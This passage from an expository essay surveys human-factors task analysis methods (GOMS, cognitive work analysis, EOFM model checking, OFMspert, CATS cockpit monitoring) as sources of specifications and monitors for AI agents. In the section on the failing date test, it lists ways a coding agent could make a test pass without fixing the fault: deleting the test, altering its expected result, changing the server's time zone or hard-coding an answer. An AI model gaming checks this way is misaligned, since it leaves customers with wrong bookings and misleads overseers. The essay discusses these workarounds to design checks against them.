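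The charts show why the simpler estimate failed. In one calling-card call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning, which saved no time because the telephonist had typed them while talking with the caller. It added one keystroke at the end, which lengthened the call. The first line of information, which the telephonist needed to choose a greeting, also appeared 0.57 seconds later on every call.

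The close match is partly due to averaging. The predicted length was more than 20 per cent too high or too low for 8 of the 15 kinds of call, although the models correctly identified the faster workstation for 12 of the 15.

This is good evidence for the second link of the chain, from observation to description, at least for routine work. Analysts can describe such work well enough to predict how long it will take on a machine they have never seen anyone use. But an accurate description can include behavior that nobody would want to require. The filmed telephonists pressed some unnecessary keys, and managers traced some of these habits to procedures no longer in force. Gray and colleagues rightly kept the extra keystrokes in their models of the old workstation, because they wanted to predict real call times. Turning those models into a specification for an agent would have made the unnecessary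 keystrokes compulsory. The study also doesn't support using selection rules as a source of specifications, because the telephonists almost never had a choice of method.

The charts do record dependencies that a specification could use. A line joins two operators when one needs information that the other produces. Without such a link, two operators can happen in either order or together, unless they need the same hand or the same eyes. A chart of the invoice task would show that an agent must find the delivery record before comparing it with the invoice. It would not necessarily show that a manager must approve a large payment first, because that rule comes from the company's policy on who may spend its money, and an agent can fill in the payment form without hearing from the manager.

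### From hands and eyes to tokens and keys

John and Kieras restrict GOMS to routine skills, and the analyst must get the top-level goals from another source. The analysis will not correct a goal that was overlooked or stated wrongly. Much of the invoice task is routine enough for GOMS. When the agent repairs the booking website, running the tests and submitting the change are also routine, but finding out whether the fault lies in the date code, the test or the machine's settings is not. John and Kieras mention research on electronics troubleshooting that had to represent people's knowledge of the system's components and structure as well as their procedures.

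The published times are also specific to human bodies, and researchers still find them useful for predicting how long people will take to do a task. In *Evaluating the Viability of Additive Models to Predict Task Completion Time*, Lane, Tahmid and colleagues (2026) predicted task times for people using augmented-reality headsets by adding up the times of individual actions, including 0.2 seconds for a blink. Several of their models came within 20 per cent of the actual times. An agent that calls a tool doesn't blink, point or move a hand to the keyboard, so neither the times nor most of the operators apply to it.

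Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, adapt KLM to agents. Their Agent-KLM counts reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while working out what to do) instead of timing mental preparation, and counts key events instead of timing finger movements. They tested it on 84 tasks in 15 text-terminal programs, such as file managers and database clients. The agent saw only the screen and could use only the keyboard. Six experienced terminal users did the same tasks.

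The people succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their first attempts and the agent in 82.9 per cent of its runs, but they often failed at different tasks. The rank correlation between their success rates was 0.35, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlations were stronger for the effort each task took. Tasks that took people more keystrokes also tended to take the agent more (a correlation of 0.77), and tasks that took people longer tended to take the agent more reasoning (0.62). The correlation between time and reasoning is harder to interpret, because the people's time included typing as well as thinking.

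Agent-KLM compares interfaces. In one pair of programs, the agent always found the database accounts it was looking for, but it needed an average of 17 key events in one program and 67 in the other, which also displayed a misleading error message. This comparison is useful to the program's designer, but it doesn't measure whether the agent behaved acceptably. Using it to score conduct could reward the wrong behavior, since an agent that paid the chair supplier without looking it up in the approved file would use fewer tokens and fewer keys. Hu and colleagues judge success separately, with tests of the final screen, the files and the state of the system. Those tests resemble the feedback tests for an HTA and are not part of KLM. The key count also loses its meaning outside the experiment, because agents that have the choice tend to write a program instead of working through a screen.

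Their recordings do suggest how detailed rules should be. Two people doing the same task typically scored about 29 on a similarity scale where 100 means identical sequences of keys. These people were experienced with terminals but new to the programs, so practised users might well have been more alike. Even so, a check that required one person's keystrokes would have rejected almost everyone else's. Repeated runs of the agent were much more alike, scoring 74 or above on every similarity measure used. An analyst who derived a specification from those runs alone could easily mistake the agent's usual method for the only acceptable one.

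## Cognitive work analysis: specifying limits instead of steps

HTA and GOMS both start from a way of doing the work, and the analyst must then decide which parts of it to require. CWA instead starts from the limits that any way of doing the work must stay within. An AI agent may well work in ways that no clerk or programmer would, so a method that doesn't prescribe steps seems like a natural source of rules for it.

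### The case against instructions

Kim Vicente, whose 1999 book on CWA is influential according to Naikar, adopted Rasmussen's division of work analyses into three kinds. Normative analysis prescribes how people should do the work, descriptive analysis records how they do it now, and formative analysis sets out the requirements that must hold for them to do it in a new and better way. A company's manual for paying invoices is normative, and Card's rules for the Xerox employees are descriptive. A formative analysis of the invoice task would contain statements such as "money leaves the company only for goods it has received", which rule out some ways of doing the task without choosing among the rest.

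Vicente classed task analysis as normative. He thought complex workplaces needed it, but that it fails in unforeseen events like those behind the accidents Rasmussen reviewed. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, add that computers handle routine conditions and leave people with the unfamiliar ones, so people have the most to do in the situations that instructions don't cover. The purposes and resources of a workplace, by contrast, stay the same across situations, and a worker who knows them can devise a new procedure on the spot.

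In their example, an analyst who watches a family come home will note that they use the front door, but may never see anyone climb through a window after forgetting the keys. Recording the house's walls, doors and windows covers both ways of getting in.

Experiments support the argument for people. Naikar reviews studies of CWA-based screens for process control, aviation and several other fields. People using these screens generally did better on complex or unusual tasks than people using existing screens, and no worse on routine tasks. The advantage remained when both kinds of screen showed only letters and numbers, so it came from the information and not just the graphics.

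However, companies often give agents routine work, the reverse of the situation Rasmussen described. Written steps may be enough for processing most invoices. Repairing code is closer to the situation he described, because programmers have usually already fixed the faults they have seen before.

### The five phases

CWA runs from the workplace to the worker:

1. Work domain analysis covers the purposes and resources of the workplace. Its main tool is the abstraction hierarchy.
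2. Control task analysis covers what people have to accomplish in recurring situations, such as a failed test. Its main tool is the decision ladder.
3. Strategies analysis covers the different ways of carrying out an activity. Analysts draw each one as a flow of information.
4. Social organisation and cooperation analysis covers who can do which work and how they share it. It reuses the tools of the earlier phases.
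5. Worker competencies analysis covers what the work demands of people's perception and thinking. It distinguishes skills (steering a car), rules (stopping at a red light) and knowledge (working out how long the drive to an unfamiliar town will take).

The fifth phase describes human abilities, so an analyst would have to redo it for agents. The analyst would also need to reconsider strategies. One way to find a fault is to form a hypothesis, work out what readings it implies, and compare them with the actual ones. Naikar reports that electronics technicians avoided this strategy because it took too much effort. Strategies analysis still includes it, because that phase covers possible strategies as well as popular ones. An agent can repeat a test a hundred times without getting tired, so rules based on the technicians' habits could exclude one of its better strategies.

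### The abstraction hierarchy

The hierarchy came partly from a study of those technicians. In 1973, Rasmussen and a colleague had six of them think aloud while they looked for faults in eight kinds of instrument. The technicians kept shifting between what an instrument was for and what its parts were physically doing. Rasmussen turned this range of viewpoints into five levels, each of which describes the whole workplace in different terms. Here they are for the team that maintains the booking website:

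| Level | What it contains | The booking website |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Why the workplace exists, and what society imposes on it | Customers can book the nights they want; programmers can keep improving the site; data-protection law |
| Values | Criteria for measuring progress and for dividing up time and money | As few wrong bookings as possible; no exposure of private data; little time with a failing main version |
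| Functions | General activities that serve the purposes, whatever the equipment | Testing, diagnosis, editing, review, keeping old versions, controlling access |
| Processes | What the objects can and cannot do | The test server runs code under its own clock and time zone; the repository restores earlier versions; a password opens the customer database |
| Objects | The things available | Date code, tests, settings files, test server, repository, passwords |

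The level above an entry gives the reason for it, and the level below gives the means. For example, the team tests its code to keep wrong bookings rare, and it can test the code because the server runs it and compares the results with expected values.

These links join things that exist, not actions. In an example that Naikar and colleagues adapt from Vicente, the hierarchy includes a furnace and a fireplace as means of keeping warm, but not the action of going down to the basement to light the fire. The entries are also categories, such as "cooking" rather than "boiling pasta", because a list of dishes would never be complete. A second dimension divides the workplace into parts, here from the whole website down to the booking pages and the function that counts nights. Analysts call the resulting grid an abstraction-decomposition space.

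### The decision ladder

The decision ladder shows the stages between noticing that something needs attention and acting on it. A person climbs the left leg to understand the situation and descends the right leg to plan a response. The boxes stand for mental activities, and the circles between them stand for what the person knows as a result.

Naikar shows a ladder for an uncrewed maritime surveillance aircraft. At the first stage, the alert, the operator asks whether there is a threat, such as bad weather. The operator next gathers information about altitude, speed and fuel, and uses it to identify the state of the system, including where the aircraft is heading and whether it is ready to land. The operator then considers options, such as a different route or destination. At the top of the ladder, the operator weighs the goal of safety against the goal of efficiency and chooses. On the way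 down, the operator decides whether the route should change (the target state), which route would be safe (the task) and what steps are needed (the procedure), then carries out the procedure.

An agent's response to a failing test fits the same ladder. The agent sees the failure, reads the expected and actual results, and works out whether the fault lies in the code, the test or the server's settings. It considers what it could change and chooses between a lasting repair and a quick one. Then it decides how the code should behave, which function to edit and what steps to take.

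Experienced people skip stages. A programmer who has seen the same fault before may go straight from the alert to the task, so a check that required evidence of every stage would raise false alarms. Most stages also leave no trace. The ladder is more useful for dividing up the work than for checking it. Naikar shades the stages that one actor handles and leaves the others to a second. The booking team could let the agent diagnose any fault but have a programmer choose the goal whenever the agent concludes that the test itself is wrong.

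### The failing date test

Suppose the test checks that a stay in Britain from 28 to 31 March 2026 counts as three nights, and the code returns two. The clocks go forward on 29 March, so only 71 hours pass between midnight at the start of 28 March and midnight at the start of 31 March. The code divides 71 by 24 and drops the remainder.

The agent could repair the code properly by counting calendar dates instead of hours. It could also stop the test from failing by deleting it, changing its expected result to two, setting the server to a time zone without summer time, or adding a line that returns three for these particular dates. Each of these workarounds would leave customers with wrong bookings.

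The links in the hierarchy show what is wrong with them. They keep an object in order (a test that passes, or no test at all) while defeating the reason for having it. Going through the levels in this way yields the following limits:

| Limit | Level | How to decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change joins the main version only after another person approves it | Function: review | Look for the approval in the repository's records | Checkable from the trace |
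| The submitted version keeps every existing test and its expected result, unless a programmer approved the difference | Function: testing | Compare the submitted version with the main one | Checkable from the trace and the stored files |
| The test server's settings stay the same | Process: running tests | Record the settings before and after, because a program the agent starts can alter them unseen | Checkable with extra logging |
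| Passwords and other credentials stay private | Value: no exposure | Search the agent's tool calls, and everything its programs send out | Checkable with extra logging, except for disguised copies |
| The team can undo every change | Function: keeping old versions | For code, confirm that the history is intact; for data and emails, log what the test runs altered or sent | Trace for code, extra logging for the rest |
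| The test still serves its original intent | Purpose: correct bookings | Read the test and find out why someone wrote it | Judgement |
| The repair removes the cause of the fault | Purpose: correct bookings | Read the code | Judgement |

The hierarchy also yields permissions. The agent may read any code, search the history, run any test, and edit its own copy of the files, in any order, because none of these actions threatens a purpose or value as long as the limits hold.

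An invariant must hold throughout a task, which is too strict for some of these limits. A programmer hunting for a fault may switch off the other tests for a few minutes to save time. An agent that does this in its own copy harms nobody, so the rule should apply only when it submits a change:

G(submit → tests_kept ∨ O test_change_approved)

Credentials need the stricter form. Deleting a password from a file that the agent has already sent out doesn't make it secret again.

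The exception for approved test changes is needed because sometimes the test itself is wrong, and a flat ban on changing tests would then block the correct repair. A program can check whether a programmer agreed that the test was wrong, though not whether the programmer was right. That judgement is left to a person, who may approve too readily.

Parts of a purpose can also be checked. A second program could count nights on a calendar for ten thousand random stays and compare its answers with those of the repaired code, which would catch the line that returns three for one pair of dates. But somebody has to know that hotel nights are counted by date, not by hour, and for many faults there is no independent calculation to compare with.

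### Do limits suit agents better than steps?

A repair can count dates, use a ready-made date library or rewrite the whole function and still stay within the limits in the table. A procedure based on one programmer's repair would rule out at least two of these approaches.

The limits don't define success, though. An agent that reads three files and stops has broken none of them. Naikar and colleagues separate purposes, which stay the same over time, from goals, which belong to a situation, and they assign goals to control task analysis. The finishing condition for the agent therefore has to come from the decision ladder:

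F(passing_change ∨ handover)

The agent must eventually submit a change that makes the failing test pass, or hand the fault to a programmer with an explanation. This specifies an outcome but not how to reach it. An analyst who stopped after the first phase of CWA, which has received by far the most research, would miss this requirement.

A more serious difficulty is that a list of checkable limits can miss the unforeseen events that motivated the method. It shares the weakness that Vicente found in instructions, because it depends on what its author thought of. "Customers can book the nights they want" applies whatever goes wrong, but a program can't check it. A program can check the rule about the server's settings, but that rule exists only because somebody foresaw that an agent might change the time zone. An agent could instead set the time zone in a start-up file that all the tests load,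 without changing the server's settings or any test. A few prohibitions covered much of the risk in the invoice task because one tool could do most of the damage, but they would cover less for an agent with a code editor, which can write anything.

Values are also hard to check because they often have no threshold. Naikar and colleagues give two criteria that a household might use. A program with access to the bank statements could check the first, that income exceeded expenses by $500 in a given week. The second, "minimise expenses", has no threshold, so no single week can violate it. They note that criteria based on social conventions and human values are usually of this second kind. "As few wrong bookings as possible" is too. The booking team could pick a number, but then it would be making policy, not describing its work. Purposes also conflict, and a fixed rule can't determine how much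 delay a more careful repair is worth.

The upper levels may be more useful as guidance than as checks. In the experiments on screens, people's performance kept improving as designers added information from higher levels of the hierarchy. Telling an agent why the date test exists might similarly steer it away from deleting the test. Checks would still cover the lower levels. Experiments would need to establish whether agents respond as people did.

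### Limits that people made

Specialists distinguish causal limits, such as the laws of physics that govern water in a reactor, from intentional limits, which exist because people agreed on them. For example, a software team may require a second programmer to review each change, but it can waive that rule when the website is down. Specialists disagree about how well CWA handles intentional limits.

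Wong, Sallis and Hare (1998) applied the abstraction hierarchy to intentional domains in *The ecological approach to interface design*, noting that it was traditionally used for physically connected systems such as process plants. Vicente's definition of a work domain reflects that background. He defined it as the system being controlled, independent of any particular worker, task or goal, which some analysts took to mean that a model must leave out automation. Naikar instead defines a work domain as the structure of the physical, social or cultural environment that limits what people do, partly to cover limits that originate in human intentions. Burns, Bryant and Chalmers (2005), in *Boundary, Purpose, and Values in Work-Domain Models*, had to extend the basic framework to model the command of a Canadian naval frigate.

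Rasmussen placed systems on a continuum, with process plants at the causal end. Offices and hospitals lie in the middle, where policies, laws, conventions and the staff's own motives shape behaviour most. Systems such as public websites, whose users bring their own goals, are at the far end. Naikar and colleagues report that building a hierarchy for these systems is very hard, if not impossible, except in very general terms. The booking website's programmers belong in the middle of the continuum and its customers at the far end.

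The distinction affects what an analyst can get from the method. Nobody has to check whether a physical limit is obeyed, because it can't be broken. The floor plan of the family's home shows every way in, but only a rule about who lives there distinguishes a burglar climbing through a window from a child who forgot the keys. Engineers can also test a model of a plant by confirming that it accounts for all the mass and energy, but an analyst has no comparable test for whether a list of office rules is complete.

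Software can partly solve this problem. If the repository blocks changes from merging without approval, the team's rule works almost like a physical limit on the agent. This suits limits on access and approval, provided that the agent can't alter the repository's settings, but it doesn't protect the test's intent.

Intentional limits are also hard to find. Naikar and colleagues warn that documents usually describe how a system works, or ought to, and seldom state the limits behind it. Staff in long-established workplaces may have stopped thinking about the reasons for their routines or made up their own. The remedy is to ask different people about different levels: managers and policymakers about purposes, and engineers about what the equipment can do. Naikar and colleagues also pass on a recommendation to interview several experts together, since experts who argue with each other can bring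 up things that none of them would mention alone.

### Constraints in recent work on AI

*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding the constraints on an AI system and putting them into a form the system can use. It starts from software design rather than CWA but draws similar distinctions. Constraints may be explicit or exist only in professional habits, and they may be hard or allow exceptions. A constraint can guide the system, block an action or be used to verify a result, and it may do more than one of these.

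Xu and colleagues applied the approach to marking exam answers, planning care for patients with chronic diseases, and predicting which of 128 local councils would get into financial trouble. The council project is the most instructive about turning observed work into a written description. Its first model exposed inconsistencies in the auditors' past assessments. On review, the auditors realised that they had confused a short-term lack of cash with long-term financial weakness, and they rewrote their criteria. Trying to automate a judgement can therefore reveal faults in how it was described. Xu and colleagues say that the second model agreed better with the auditors, but they don't measure how often any of the three systems kept within its constraints.

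*Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) applies CWA to language models. Figueiredo spent seven weeks studying how 23 Brazilian children, parents and teachers used voice assistants and similar programs. She used CWA to map what they did and turned the results into "recipes", structured prompts that imitate the way parents help with homework. In 1,200 simulated conversations, a language model with a recipe asked more and better questions than the same model without one, and its language was better suited to the child's age. This is evidence that a description of observed behaviour can change what a model does. But a recipe guides the conversation along a tree, so it resembles a procedure more than a set of limits. Figueiredo also measured the quality of the dialogue, not how often the model violated limits.

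Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined CWA with model-driven engineering to design machines that cooperate better with people. In model-driven engineering, software generates parts of a system from formal models. He verified the automated design process by simulation, which tests how well designers can turn an analysis into a system but not whether an AI agent would respect the limits the analysis identified.

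A researcher could test the limits on agents with simple equipment. For the failing date test, the researcher could collect a hundred repairs by different agents and have programmers who know the website sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. The researcher could then run the checks on the same repairs and count the false alarms and missed violations.

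## Task models checked by machine: proofs and cockpit monitoring

Engineers have been turning task models into checks on human work since the 1980s. Some programs search a model of the work for dangers before anyone carries it out, while others follow an operator's actions as they happen and flag errors. Much of this research builds on the operator function model (OFM), which Christine Mitchell of the Georgia Institute of Technology developed to describe how people control complex machinery. Like an HTA, an OFM breaks an operator's functions down into single actions. It specifies the conditions that start or end each activity in a form that a program can test against data from the machine, whereas an HTA's plans are written in English.

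### Task models that a program can search

*A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) describes a formal version of the OFM, the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM). An activity in an EOFM can have three conditions. The precondition must hold before the activity starts, the repeat condition determines whether it runs again, and the completion condition specifies what is true once it has finished. The completion condition serves much the same purpose as feedback in Annett's version of HTA.

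A "decomposition operator" then states how many parts of the activity must happen, and in what order:

| Operator | What must happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ord | All the parts, in the listed order | Open the invoice, then look for its purchase order |
| and | All the parts, in any order | Find the purchase order and the delivery record |
| xor | Exactly one part | Pay the supplier or pass the invoice to staff |
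| or | At least one part | Search for the order by number, by supplier or by item |
| optor | Any number of parts, or none | Look at the supplier's earlier invoices |
| sync | All the parts at the same moment | Switch on cruise control while releasing the accelerator |

The operators "and", "or" and "optor" each have two versions, one that keeps the parts separate and one that lets them overlap. "Optor" is especially useful for checking because it lets the analyst include actions that the task allows but doesn't require. With it, an agent that opens last month's invoice to work out an abbreviation could pass even under a closed reading of the invoice tree.

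Each activity is ready, executing or done. It starts when its parent is executing, the operator permits it and its precondition holds. If its completion condition already holds by then, it goes straight to done, so a driver already at the right speed skips "accelerate". Otherwise it finishes when enough of its parts have finished and its completion condition holds.

Bolton and colleagues wrote a program that translates these rules into the input language of a model checker. A formal model lists the variables of a system and the ways they can change. The model checker searches every state the model can reach for a breach of a stated property. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led to the breach, called a counterexample. The model has to cover the equipment and its surroundings as well as the person.

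### The cruise-control example

Bolton and colleagues tried this on a driver with cruise control who is approaching a traffic light. The car can stand still or move at three speeds, and the road has seven positions, the last of which is the intersection. Partway along, another car may join from a ramp. The driver's task model has three main activities: driving at the desired speed, making room for merging traffic, and responding to the light. The property to check is that the car never reaches the intersection, still moving, on red:

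G ¬(at_intersection ∧ moving ∧ red)

The model checker found a counterexample:

1. The driver accelerates from slow to moderate, which is the speed he wants.
2. He switches on cruise control and takes his foot off the accelerator.
3. A car is joining from the ramp. He accelerates to let it in behind him, and the light turns yellow.
4. He takes his foot off the accelerator again to roll to a stop. The car slows, and the light turns red.
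5. Having felt the car slow, he does nothing more. But cruise control keeps the car at moderate speed, and it enters the intersection on red.

The driver followed the task model throughout, but he could only tell whether cruise control was on by noticing whether the car kept its speed when he released the accelerator. Bolton and colleagues added an indicator light to the car and changed the driver's conditions so that he checks the light before rolling to a stop. The model checker then found no violation.

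A monitor that compared this driver's conduct with the original task model would have found no deviation. Model checking can therefore find a fault in a description before anyone enforces it. Plan 4 of the invoice tree has such a fault, because it covers a manager who approves or refuses a large payment but not one who never answers. If the model allowed the manager to stay silent, model checking would produce a counterexample to the rule that every opened invoice leads to a payment or a handover.

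### Generating properties and errors

Somebody still has to state the properties to be checked, but a program can write many of them. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes patterns that Campos and Harrison collected for checking a device's controls. Some specify that a user can reach a given state or will see the result of an action, and others that the controls support a particular task. For a medical syringe pump with 54 interface states, Campos and Harrison wrote a property for each pair of states to show how a user could get from one to the other.

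A program can generate properties from a task model just as mechanically. Every activity in an EOFM is ready, executing or done, so for each activity the program can write one property stating that it can start and another stating that it always finishes once started. An activity that can never start probably has contradictory conditions. Checking the second property would reveal the missing branch for the silent manager even if nobody had suspected it.

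Analysts can also use models to look for human error. Bolton and colleagues describe work by Blandford, Curzon and others, who modeled what a user wants and knows, and used verification to find mistakes the user might plausibly make. These included repeating an action, leaving one out, acting too early and doing things in the wrong order. The user might also forget the steps that remain after reaching the main goal, which the researchers illustrated with a vending machine.

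An EOFM offers a more direct method, in which the analyst can let an activity start, repeat or finish when its conditions don't hold, then run the search again. Letting "enter the payment" repeat would reproduce trace C, in which the agent paid the supplier twice, and would show whether the payment program stops the second payment or a separate check is needed. This method finds errors where a listed action is done at the wrong time. It would not find an agent that makes up an amount unless the analyst put false amounts into the model.

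### How far the search reaches

The main technical limit is the number of states, because each new variable multiplies it. Bolton and colleagues benchmarked models of one person pressing keys to reach a single goal, and some of the models with overlapping actions still had over half a trillion states. The model checker could handle these, although running times differed by a factor of seven between models of roughly equal size. In earlier work, a simplified model of a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief was about the largest that a high-end desktop computer could verify. Continuous quantities such as speed usually have to be reduced to a few discrete values.

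A task model can make the search smaller because it leaves out everything the person would not do, but the proof then holds only for people who follow the task model. A proof that the invoice procedure is safe would not cover an AI agent that departs from the procedure, so developers would also need a monitor to detect or block departures.

The model must also be accurate. In their review, Bolton and colleagues warn that verification can find problems the real system doesn't have and miss ones it does. But making a model more realistic doesn't always help. The driver in the cruise-control model had no memory of switching the cruise control on. Adding that memory would have made him more realistic, but the search would then have missed the hazard.

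The invoice task is small enough to check by machine, with five invoice states, six tools and a few facts about the supplier and the documents. The booking website is too large to check in full. An analyst could check the procedure for submitting and reviewing a change, but not every repair an agent might write.

### OFMspert: working out what an action is for

OFMspert (Operator Function Model Expert System), which Mitchell's group first built in 1986, tracked operators at a simulated NASA satellite control centre. The operators monitor data from the satellites, replace failed equipment and find equipment for unscheduled contacts. When an event such as a failure calls for action, OFMspert adds the relevant functions and tasks from the model to a running record. It then links each of the operator's actions to every current task the action could support, and later events determine which one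 it was. If two satellites are sending data and the operator opens the main page of readings, OFMspert counts this as checking on both.

Mitchell (1990), in *Operator Function Modeling*, reports two tests of these interpretations. In the first, an expert studied logs of 30 hours of work by ten operators and judged what each action was for. In the second, two operators explained their actions aloud over seven sessions. Mitchell (1989), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks*, gives the average agreement for 13 kinds of action, including these:

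| Action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with the operators' own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Set up equipment for a satellite | 100% | 100% |
| Release the equipment afterwards | 97.1% | 100% |
| Set up equipment again after a scheduling failure | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Replace a piece of equipment | 75.3% | 94.8% |
| Open the equipment schedule | 21.8% | 90.3% |
| Open the page of events | 17.7% | 53.9% |
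| Open the page of pending items | 16.7% | 33.3% |

OFMspert did best with commands that changed the equipment and worst with some requests for information. Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to planning and browsing, which the model left out. This pattern helps anyone checking conduct, because the commands that can do damage are mostly the ones whose purpose is easy to identify.

The expert may also have misjudged from the log why operators opened the equipment schedule page. OFMspert's explanations rarely matched the expert's, but they usually matched the reasons operators gave for their own actions. The comparison is rough because only two operators gave their reasons, and the expert had judged different operators. Still, researchers who use experts to grade agents' traces could get similar misjudgments.

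Both tests concern the second link in the chain, from observed work to description. They measured whether OFMspert identified the purpose of an action but did not test whether it could tell good conduct from bad.

An attempt to follow pilots of the Boeing 727 was less successful. *GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999) explains that navigation in this older cockpit consists mainly of continuous activities, which a model made of separate states represents poorly. Later aircraft such as the Boeing 757 have a "glass cockpit", named after its screens, where pilots do much of their flying by pressing switches that put the autopilot into different modes. A monitor can follow these switch presses much more easily. An agent's tool calls are also separate events, so monitoring an agent is more like monitoring the later cockpit.

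### CATS: conditions instead of a sequence

The Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS), which Callantine and colleagues built for the Boeing 757 and 767, stores the conditions under which a pilot should preferably perform each action. It predicts an action when those conditions hold, along with the conditions of every activity above it in the tree. In simplified form, two of its entries are:

```
Dial the altitude knob
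   when the altitude on the panel differs from the cleared altitude.

Press the VNAV switch
   when the altitude on the panel matches the cleared altitude,
   VNAV is off, and the aircraft is not already levelling off.
```

The cleared altitude is the altitude air traffic control has told the crew to fly to. In VNAV (vertical navigation) mode, the autopilot follows the climb or descent programmed into the flight computer.

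The knob comes before the switch because turning the knob makes the condition for the switch true, not because the model contains a rule about their order. If the panel already has the right altitude, CATS doesn't predict that the pilot will turn the knob. If the conditions for two actions hold at once, it predicts both, and the pilot can do them in either order. A fixed sequence would need a separate version for each of these cases.

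NASA's *Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS)* describes how the program classifies an operator's action as the preferred one, part of a valid alternative method, or an error of commission. CATS reports an error of omission if the operator fails to do something the situation requires. It also detects the right action with the wrong value, such as a pilot dialing 15,000 feet after a clearance to 16,000.

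The same approach would help with the invoice. The entry for "enter the payment" could list the facts that must be true at that moment, whatever order the agent established them in. A check based on this entry would accept trace B and reject trace C, provided that the payment program has recorded the first payment. The HTA rules gave the same results once they included a ban on second payments.

### Forty-two seconds in a Boeing 757

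In *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data*, Callantine ran CATS on data from a real flight of a NASA research aircraft. The crew could climb using VNAV, the preferred mode in the model, or FL CH (flight level change), a simpler mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel.

1. Air traffic control clears the crew to climb to 16,000 feet from 12,000. CATS predicts that a pilot will dial in the new altitude.
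2. A pilot presses VNAV instead. CATS has no matching prediction and waits for more data.
3. VNAV does not engage, because it needs a new target altitude first. CATS flags the press as an error.
4. A pilot starts turning the altitude knob. The value is still wrong, but CATS doesn't flag it, because the pilot has only just begun.
5. The other pilot presses VNAV again before the new altitude is in place. CATS later flags this press as well.
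6. With the altitude set, CATS predicts VNAV. A pilot presses FL CH twice, perhaps the second time to make sure. FL CH engages, and CATS accepts both presses as a valid alternative.
7. The aircraft begins to climb. The crew then presses VNAV, as predicted.

A check that required "dial the altitude, then press VNAV" would also have rejected the FL CH presses, even though they started the climb.

Callantine notes that the errors did not compromise safety and that it would be unreasonable to impose strict procedures on pilots during a flight test. CATS was therefore comparing the crew with a standard they did not have to follow, which weakens any claim about which mode they should have used. This matters less for the two flagged presses, which could not have engaged VNAV whatever the crew's instructions were.

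The example also shows that this method is hard to use for blocking actions, because CATS could not classify the first VNAV press or the FL CH presses until the aircraft had responded. That is still soon enough to grade a flight or warn a crew.

### Ten pilots and 2,089 actions

A larger test took place in a simulator. Callantine and colleagues had ten airline pilots fly five routes each, from take-off to the final approach, while CATS followed them live. They counted an explanation as correct if CATS linked the action to the mode that the pilot actually used, so the result depended little on anyone's opinion. The 2,089 actions fell into these groups:

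| Result | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Predicted and correctly explained | 51% |
| Not predicted, but correctly explained afterwards | 28% |
| Pilot errors | 2% |
| Explainable with minor changes to CATS | 13% |
| Unexplained and in need of further research | 6% |

Callantine and colleagues conclude that CATS can explain 94 per cent of actions with minor changes, but that figure includes the pilots' errors and relies on changes the researchers had not yet tested. As built, CATS correctly explained 79 per cent, which is respectable for a description of skilled work but would not be good enough for automatic enforcement.

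Blocking unpredicted actions would have been especially disruptive, because CATS failed to predict 982 of the actions, or 47 per cent, and most of these were legitimate. If CATS had also treated every unfulfilled prediction as an omission, nearly all of those alarms would have been false. The pilots never performed 317 of the predicted actions, usually because the situation changed or they chose another mode, and the study recorded only one real omission.

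Many of the failures came from ordinary gaps in the task model. About 36 per cent of the actions that CATS did not explain were heading adjustments that pilots made while the autopilot was following a programmed route. These adjustments, which the model did not include, had no effect on the route. Pilots made them to line up a marker on the screen with the planned track, so that they could more easily see whether the autopilot was following it.

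Other failures occurred because the model tied an action too closely to one method. It treated setting the altitude as preparation for a particular mode, but pilots set it whenever they received a new clearance, before choosing a mode. Callantine and colleagues proposed making it a separate task, as it is in the model Callantine later used for the flight data. Analysts who write checks for agents should expect to make many such corrections after comparing a first draft with real traces.

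The genuine errors were mostly minor. Pilots often pressed VNAV after the aircraft had begun to level off. Some pressed VNAV or FL CH without first setting a new altitude, much like the crew of the research aircraft.

The CATS studies did not test the fourth link, whether checking improves conduct, but an older experiment described by Callantine and colleagues did. Hammer, Rouse and Rouse built a cockpit display that dimmed each step of a procedure once the crew had performed it. They collected simulator data from four two-person crews in one normal flight and two emergencies. Compared with printed checklists, the display virtually eliminated procedural errors. The sample was small, and the crews were following written procedures, so nobody had to work out the right steps by observing the crews.

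### What the cockpit supplied

CATS depended on conditions that many workplaces don't meet. According to Callantine and colleagues, a program must be able to obtain the state of the system and the operator's current goals, and standard procedures must exist. It also helped that there were few controls, with only 15 kinds of action for CATS to handle in the simulator.

The agents in the accounts department and on the booking website have even fewer tools. But a workaround and a correct repair can both appear in the trace as "edit a file", so the number of tools is a poor indicator of how hard an agent is to check.

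The software agent's repository records the state of the system better, in some ways, than the pilots' aircraft did, because it keeps every version of the code. The research aircraft recorded its instruments and switches more than five times a second, but not what pilots typed into the flight computer, so CATS could not follow that part of their work. For the software agent, the missing data is mostly about what its programs do outside the repository. The accounts department has good records of orders and payments, but they may not match what happened. For example, a delivery record may list 40 chairs when fewer arrived.

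The pilots' goals were unusually explicit. A clearance to 16,000 feet gives a program a number to compare with the altitude on the panel. But CATS did not receive the clearances automatically during the research flight, so Callantine had to take them from observations in the cockpit. The goal in handling an invoice is almost as explicit, because the purchase order states the items, quantities and prices. The instruction "Repair the failing test" is much less explicit, because its only measurable target is a test that no longer fails, and an agent can meet that target with a workaround.

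The aircraft's own systems also did some of the checking. VNAV would not engage without a new altitude, so the failed press was visible in the data. Similarly, CATS could reasonably accept FL CH once it had engaged. Office and software tools often lack such safeguards. The payment program accepted the second payment just as it had the first, and a test server reports success after someone removes the only failing test. A monitor that accepted any unexpected action that had its intended effect would miss both violations.

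## The record in nuclear power, aviation and medicine

The pilots that CATS tracked worked under written procedures, as reactor operators and hospital pharmacists do. Mistakes in these jobs can kill, so regulators and employers have paid for a lot of task analysis, and researchers have studied what happens when skilled people depart from the rules. The evidence is about people, but anyone writing rules for AI agents will face many of the same problems.

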